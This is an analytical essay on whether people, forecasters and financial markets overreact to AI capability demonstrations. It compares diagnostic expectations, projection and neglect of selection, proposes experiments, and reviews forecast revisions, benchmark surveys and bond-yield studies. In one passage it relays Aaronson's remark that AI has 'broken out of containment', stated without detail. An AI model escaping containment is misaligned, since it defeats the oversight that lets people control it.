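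Diagnostic expectations still don't explain participants' estimates when humans are the comparison case. If people solve 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and ChatGPT solves 82% of both, ChatGPT differs from people most in its success on hard problems. With θ = 0.5, the rule for yes-or-no events gives beliefs of 76% for easy problems and 95% for hard ones. Participants' estimates instead fell from about 90% for easy problems to about 65% for hard ones. This decline is consistent with projection, which understates how AI differs from people, but not with a contrast that exaggerates the difference.

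Projection is closer to the other meaning of representativeness, which is resemblance. A chatbot that writes like a clever person seems likely to have a clever person's strengths and weaknesses. Projection also lasts longer than a diagnostic overreaction to last month's news. After 60 rounds of feedback, many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still treated the AI like a person.

A viewer can make both mistakes. Someone who projects and has a θ of 0.5 would put the chance of a strong AI at 87% after a success on a hard problem, instead of 78%. Projection isn't always a mistake, though. On *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark in which language models predict the results of scientific experiments, the models did worse on questions that human experts rated as harder. Where difficulty for humans is a good guide to difficulty for AI, a viewer who relies on it may be roughly right, and any remaining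 overreaction needs another explanation.

### Selected demonstrations and vivid ones

Companies choose which demonstrations to show, which makes a successful one weaker evidence of a robot's ability. Suppose a strong robot succeeds in cleaning a kitchen in 70% of attempts and a weak one in 20%, and a viewer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be either. If the company committed to showing a single attempt before knowing the result, a success should raise the viewer's estimate that the robot is strong from 50% to 78%. But if the company films ten attempts and shows a successful one, even a weak robot will produce at least one success 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 3.5 to 1.12, and the viewer's estimate should rise to only 53%.

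A viewer who forgets about the other attempts will still say 78%. Diagnostic exaggeration alone would raise the estimate from 53% to 78% only if θ were about 10, far above the values economists have estimated from forecasts. So even a very large overreaction to a demonstration wouldn't show that people have diagnostic expectations. Neglecting selection can also make people too pessimistic, since users who share screenshots of an AI's silliest mistakes rarely share its ordinary successes.

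Vividness may also make a demonstration more influential. A video of a robot at work is easier to remember than a success rate, and may affect people more even if both contain the same information, though the evidence on vivid news in general is limited.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing everyone the same demonstration and changing what surrounds it. They would need a collection of real AI systems with known records on many tasks. Participants would study some of those records, watch a clip of one unnamed system solving a problem, and predict whether it would solve a second problem, with a reward for accuracy. The researchers would then vary three things at random:

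- **The comparison case.** Everyone learns at the start how well experts expected current systems to do last month, and what systems could do three years ago. Just before the prediction, the researchers remind each participant of only one of these. The reminder adds no information, so it shouldn't affect a rational prediction.
- **The disclosure of failures.** Everyone knows that the clip shows a success chosen from ten attempts. Half the participants also see how the other nine turned out.
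- **The true correlation between the tasks.** For half the participants, systems that solve the first problem usually solve the second as well. For the other half, they do no better on it than other systems. In both cases, *people* who can solve the first problem can usually solve the second.

| What changes | Diagnostic expectations | Projection | Neglect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of older systems instead of last month's outlook | More optimism | No difference | No difference |
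| Participants see the other nine attempts | Little difference on average | Little difference on average | Much less optimism on average |
| Success on the first problem doesn't predict success on the second | No reaction to the clip | Optimism anyway | No reaction to the clip |

The prediction about failures applies to the average over many systems. Seeing the other nine attempts will make a rational viewer more confident in some systems and less confident in others, but these changes cancel out because she had already allowed for failures she couldn't see. In the robot example, her average belief that the robot is strong would stay at 53%. The average belief of a viewer who had forgotten about selection would fall from 78% to 53%.

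Since everyone watches the same clip, vividness can't explain a difference between the groups. An extra group could instead read a one-sentence description of the result, which would show how much the clip adds. It would also be useful to have participants bid for the use of the system, as Anthis and colleagues did, because their participants' ratings of AI changed in a way that their bids did not.

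The effect of the comparison case is the most important for diagnostic expectations, and detecting it may not require a huge sample. In the robot example, comparing the outlook with older robots instead of last month's expectations lowered the believed chance of a late arrival by 9 or 10 percentage points. If participants' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 to 120 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

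## Whether AI forecasts and markets overreact to capability demonstrations

Outside an experiment, researchers have to rely on forecasts published before and after AI announcements, and on share and bond prices around the same dates, because they can't show everyone the same demonstration and vary its context. The diagnostic expectations model predicts that both forecasts and prices will move too far after a demonstration, and that on average part of the move will later reverse, even if no contrary news arrives.

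Suppose a company is about to attempt a difficult demonstration. A rational forecaster puts the chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028 at 20%. A success should raise her forecast to 50%, and a failure should lower it to 5%. Success has a one-in-three chance, so her expected forecast after the demonstration is still 20%. With θ = 0.5, a diagnostic forecaster would go to 67% after a success and to about 2% after a failure. If nothing else happened, the diagnostic forecast would then return to 50% or 5%.

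A forecast that rises after a demonstration and then falls back supports the diagnostic expectations model only if later bad news doesn't explain the fall. A rational forecaster would also lower her forecast if a disappointing product came out in the meantime. Because AI news arrives nearly every week, researchers need enough cases for the later good and bad news to cancel out.

### Measuring excess movement

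Augenblick and Rabin's test suits forecasts like these. For a rational forecaster, movement (the sum of the squared changes in a probability p) on average equals the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as p × (1 − p).

Suppose someone's forecast goes from 20% to 50% after a demonstration and then back to 25%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.3² + 0.25² = 0.1525. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), rises from 0.16 to 0.1875, which is a reduction of −0.0275. Her movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.1525 − (−0.0275) = 0.18, which looks like clear overreaction.

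The return to 25% contributes nothing to that excess, because any change from 50% produces exactly as much movement as it removes uncertainty (here 0.0625 of each). The whole 0.18 comes from the jump to 50%, which the rational forecaster in the earlier example also makes whenever the demonstration succeeds. When it fails, she drops to 5%, and her movement is 0.09 less than the fall in uncertainty. Failures are twice as common as successes, so her average excess is zero.

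A single forecast path is therefore almost no evidence of whether a forecaster overreacts, and a badly chosen collection of paths can mislead. A researcher who gathered only the questions on which AI had surprised everybody would find excess movement even in perfectly rational forecasts, so the sample has to include failed demonstrations and quiet months. In the example, the diagnostic forecaster's movement averages 0.103 across successes and failures, while her uncertainty falls by an average of 0.045, so with enough questions the test would detect her overreaction.

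Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. The organisers paid volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so carelessness may have caused some of the movement. Still, these results are a reasonable guess at what a similar study of forecasts about AI would find.

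Augenblick and Rabin's method is good at detecting people who keep giving every signal too much weight, but another test may work better for diagnostic expectations. If people overreact and soon correct themselves, Augenblick and Rabin suggest checking whether successive revisions tend to go in opposite directions.

Neither test works well on the most popular kind of AI forecast, which is a date. Like a path of inflation forecasts, a path of expected dates can't show irrationality by itself. Median dates have the further problem that even a rational forecaster can expect them to move in a particular direction. Suppose general AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, and next month's news will reveal which. The median is now 2028, and it will either stay there or jump to 2050. A rational forecaster would expect it to move later on average, so a shift to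 a later median isn't in itself evidence that people had been too excited.

### Forecasts of general AI from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. Its definition includes robotics, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers too strict. The median has moved in both directions:

| Date of the forecast | Median arrival date |
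|---|---|
| February 2025 | about 2031 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 |

The 2025 figures come from 80,000 Hours and from a Metaculus page by Anthony (2020). 80,000 Hours reported in February 2026 that the median had shifted two years later over the course of a year. Longterm Wiki saved the Metaculus page in February and March 2026. The last figure is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

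OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and announced the much stronger o3 that December. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares 15 forecasts, mostly by individual researchers. Most of them moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 only one moved earlier and several moved later, which could be the reversal that the model predicts after an overreaction.

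The forecasters had reasons for moving their forecasts later, though. Ryan Greenblatt explained his in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%. Progress had sped up by one measure from the testing organisation METR, which tracks how long the software tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability take humans. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt lowered his odds because he had thought a much bigger jump was quite plausible, and it hadn't happened.

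A rational forecaster would revise her forecast when a plausible jump fails to arrive, but a diagnostic forecaster could honestly give the same reason for revising hers. If o3 had made her expect too much of 2025, an ordinary year would have disappointed her. We therefore can't tell from forecasters' stated reasons whether they were correcting an earlier overreaction. We would need to know whether their expectations at the start of the year had been reasonable. One commenter on Greenblatt's post had the opposite worry, that he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI may have designed to be cheap to run.

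Some forecast revisions had little to do with news. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A significant part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Also, not all forecasters moved their forecasts earlier after o1 and o3. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and the scenario's publication the next spring, a period that includes both announcements.

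In 2026 the group's forecasts came back:

- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines and better methods.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI would probably replace human researchers at the leading company during 2027. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

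The November revision followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The two ends of that range have very different implications, so the estimate is fairly weak evidence of how fast progress is. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact most to weak evidence. If the group did overreact, its forecasts should on average move part of the way back in 2027, even if AI research goes exactly as a rational forecaster would have expected in November.

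The group's record so far looks more like underreaction, if anything. It lengthened its timelines twice and then shortened them three times, whereas someone who overreacts and then corrects herself would tend to change direction more often. But the milestones differed between updates, and five revisions is a very small sample. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would be at most one change of direction about 31% of the time. FutureSearch's comparison found that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier, and its author admits to having a feeling about which way the next revision will go, which by the rational standard is a reason to revise now.

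The Metaculus figures are no more decisive. By rough interpolation, they imply that the probability of general AI arriving by 2031 was 50% in February 2025, 37% a year later and perhaps 55% in November 2026. The total movement (the sum of squared changes) is about 0.05, while uncertainty hardly changed, so there is some excess movement. But Augenblick and Rabin's method requires movement of at least 2.69 to reject rationality from a single path that starts at 50%. The median can also change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind.

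Surveys of AI researchers show a larger jump. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in a 2023 survey than in one from 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording the same question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the shift between the surveys. No comparable survey had followed by early 2026, so nobody knows whether the researchers' answers moved back.

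### Forecasts with a known outcome

Resolved forecasts can show whether people expected too much, but Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The most useful case is a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people answered before the demonstration and some after.

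The clearest comparison is for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% before o3, and OpenAI reported 24% for o3. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. According to an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the o3 announcement and around 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, because o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. The median therefore rose from about 11% to about 51%.

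People moved their forecasts by 40 points when 30 would have been right. If a rational forecaster would have expected exactly this outcome after o3, θ would be about 0.33. Epoch AI's analysis describes the same mistake by its own author, who expected in May 2025 that the final score would be clearly above 50% and now thinks he updated too much on o3.

However, the two medians come from different people, and one benchmark in one year is a single outcome. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured more than about 19% for o3. A forecaster who subtracted the five-point difference would have predicted 46% instead of 51%, and one who scaled her forecast down in proportion would have predicted 40%. The inflated score could therefore explain between half and all of the overshoot.

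The starting figures were off in other parts of the survey too:

| Question | Starting figure in the survey | More accurate starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (after o3) | 24% | 19% | about 51% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% (after o3) | 62% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 45% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

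For SWE-bench, o3's score counted the best of five attempts, though the question allowed only one. For Cybench, the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on numbers for OpenAI from the previous August. In all four cases, the median erred in the same direction as the starting figure. Taking a company's number at face value misreads what the demonstration showed, so it would distort forecasts even if θ were zero.

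The starting figures don't fully explain the low forecasts. Many people seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. People were also overconfident about revenue. Of the 111 who gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual figure, only 58% gave one that did.

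Constant caution about revenue would produce these low forecasts even if people's revisions were the right size, so the forecasts alone don't show underreaction. To show it, we would need the same people's forecasts at several dates, from which we could calculate an error-on-revision slope. The survey collected only one forecast per person, so it can't show underreaction for revenue or Cybench. Epoch AI gives medians from before and after o3 only for FrontierMath, where the response to o3 was too large.

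The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Inattention to AI news would be a surprising reason for such people to have underpredicted revenue. A better explanation may be that they knew much less about sales than about benchmarks.

### Share prices and bond yields

Share prices are an imperfect measure of what investors think AI can do, because they also depend on expected profits, the rate at which investors discount them, and the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that if an AI company's shares look too expensive, investors may be mistaken, or the analyst's model may have left out future growth or misjudged the risk.

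In the best-known episode, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. The shares rose by about 9% the next day, recovering a little over two fifths of the loss. The fall was large and partly reversed, but this is a single case, and people remember it because it was so extreme. It also concerned profits more than capabilities. Investors had to decide whether cheaper AI would reduce or increase the demand for chips, and they could reasonably have changed their minds overnight.

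In February 2026 software companies' shares fell as investors raised their estimates of what AI could do and worried that it would replace the companies' products. If the shares later recovered because investors decided AI was less capable than they had feared, that would suggest their estimates had been too high. But the shares might also recover because investors decided that software companies could profit from AI, which would not suggest this.

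*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2025) models an economy in which investors temporarily overvalue AI companies, and the high prices encourage them to build data centres and other AI capital. If they build enough before prices fall, the economy becomes permanently richer. A crash in AI shares would then show that investors had overestimated their returns, even though the technology was real.

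Government bonds avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on any company's profits. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The fall began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

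To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the chance of a result this strong was about 4% with a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 13% with 30 days. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about the release dates, gave 8% and 15%. So the evidence that yields react is moderately good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

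They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13, so a new model was often not good news about the pace of progress. The fall in yields occurred mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

Yields fell after AI model releases, and it is hard to say why. In standard theory, they should rise if people expect much faster growth or fear that AI will kill everyone, because in both cases people save less. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. They also consider why yields might fall even if investors expect more growth, for example because AI enriches people who save a lot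 or makes government debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields rise after releases of models that anyone can download and fall after releases of other models. Both kinds can be very capable, so part of the reaction is probably about who will benefit.

We can't say whether this reaction was too large without knowing what the correct reaction was. A later reversal would be evidence of overreaction, but six weeks is too short to look for one, because the original version of the model compares the present with the previous quarter, and some estimates of the comparison period are far longer. A longer window would include other releases, since 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025, or about one every 16 trading days.

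Thirty lasting declines of 0.05 percentage points would together reduce expected growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. This suggests that either the declines didn't last or, as seems at least as likely, they reflected something other than growth.

### After the mathematical results of autumn 2026

The AI demonstrations of autumn 2026 were more striking than those of any earlier season. In October OpenAI released a collection of 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics, which Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026).

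The Metaculus median moved nearly two and a half years earlier between March and November. The shift can't be attributed to the mathematics, because there are no dated figures in between, and METR's estimate and eight months of other news fell in the same period. The November figure may predate the Riemann proof. The question also requires a system with general robotic abilities, so a theorem should have only a modest effect on the answer.

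Forecasters who explained their revisions in November pointed to METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to it from many sceptics and from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. METR's figure was much less spectacular than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it bore more directly on how soon AI might automate research. The model predicts this response from informed people, because θ multiplies the change in the rational forecast, regardless of how dramatic the event is.

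In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that anyone who had followed the field closely already knew that AI could solve problems of that difficulty, since a Google model had solved a medium-hard one from a similar contest a few months before. Such a person had almost no news to exaggerate, while someone who hadn't been following had good reason to revise their beliefs a lot. We therefore can't infer much about θ from the size of the public's reaction unless we also know what people believed beforehand.

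Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics react too little. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems or broke out of containment. He complains that now that both have happened, people say they never doubted it and name some further achievement that would change their minds.

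Someone who said an event would change her mind, and then didn't change it when the event happened, has underreacted by her own earlier standard. She may have been stubborn, but she may also have come to expect the event gradually, so that little of it was news by the time it happened. Or she may have learned that AI can be superb at mathematics and still poor at housework, which makes a proof weaker evidence of other abilities than people assumed twenty years ago. Aaronson describes a general attitude, and we would need individual records to tell these explanations apart.

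### What would allow an estimate of θ

Researchers could get such records by asking people for conditional forecasts. Before a demonstration, a forecaster would give her current probability of some milestone and her probability if the demonstration succeeds. Suppose she says 20% now and 35% after a success, then says 45% when the demonstration succeeds. She had planned to raise her log odds by 0.77 and actually raised them by 1.19, which is 1.55 times as much, so her θ would be about 0.55. If she had said only 27% after the success, she would have underreacted.

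A single answer could mislead, because a real demonstration has details that she couldn't have anticipated, but over many demonstrations the surprises should cancel out. A more serious worry is that she may also exaggerate when she imagines the success. Her conditional forecast would then be too high, and the estimate of θ would be too low. To check for this, researchers could ask her again some months later. If her later forecasts tended to fall below the conditional ones, that would suggest that she had exaggerated both times.

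Researchers could instead follow the same people's forecasts of benchmark scores on fixed dates and test whether revisions after a demonstration predict later revisions in the opposite direction. If everyone starts from a rational forecast and equally large news arrives in the period after the demonstration, the slope of the later revision on the earlier one is −θ/(1 + θ), which is −0.33 for θ = 0.5 and −0.17 for θ = 0.2. Researchers would need about 70 independent demonstrations for an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 280 for the smaller one. Andrews and Farboodi found only 30 major release dates in three years.

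Recruiting more forecasters would not solve this, because they would all see the same demonstrations. Asking about many different abilities would help more, as long as a release brings different news about each. Researchers should use individual forecasts rather than an average, which can respond too slowly even when every individual overreacts. They would also have to choose the questions and dates before anyone knew which demonstrations would impress people, and give every forecaster accurate starting scores. Without accurate scores, they might mistake an inflated benchmark result for overreaction, as with o3.
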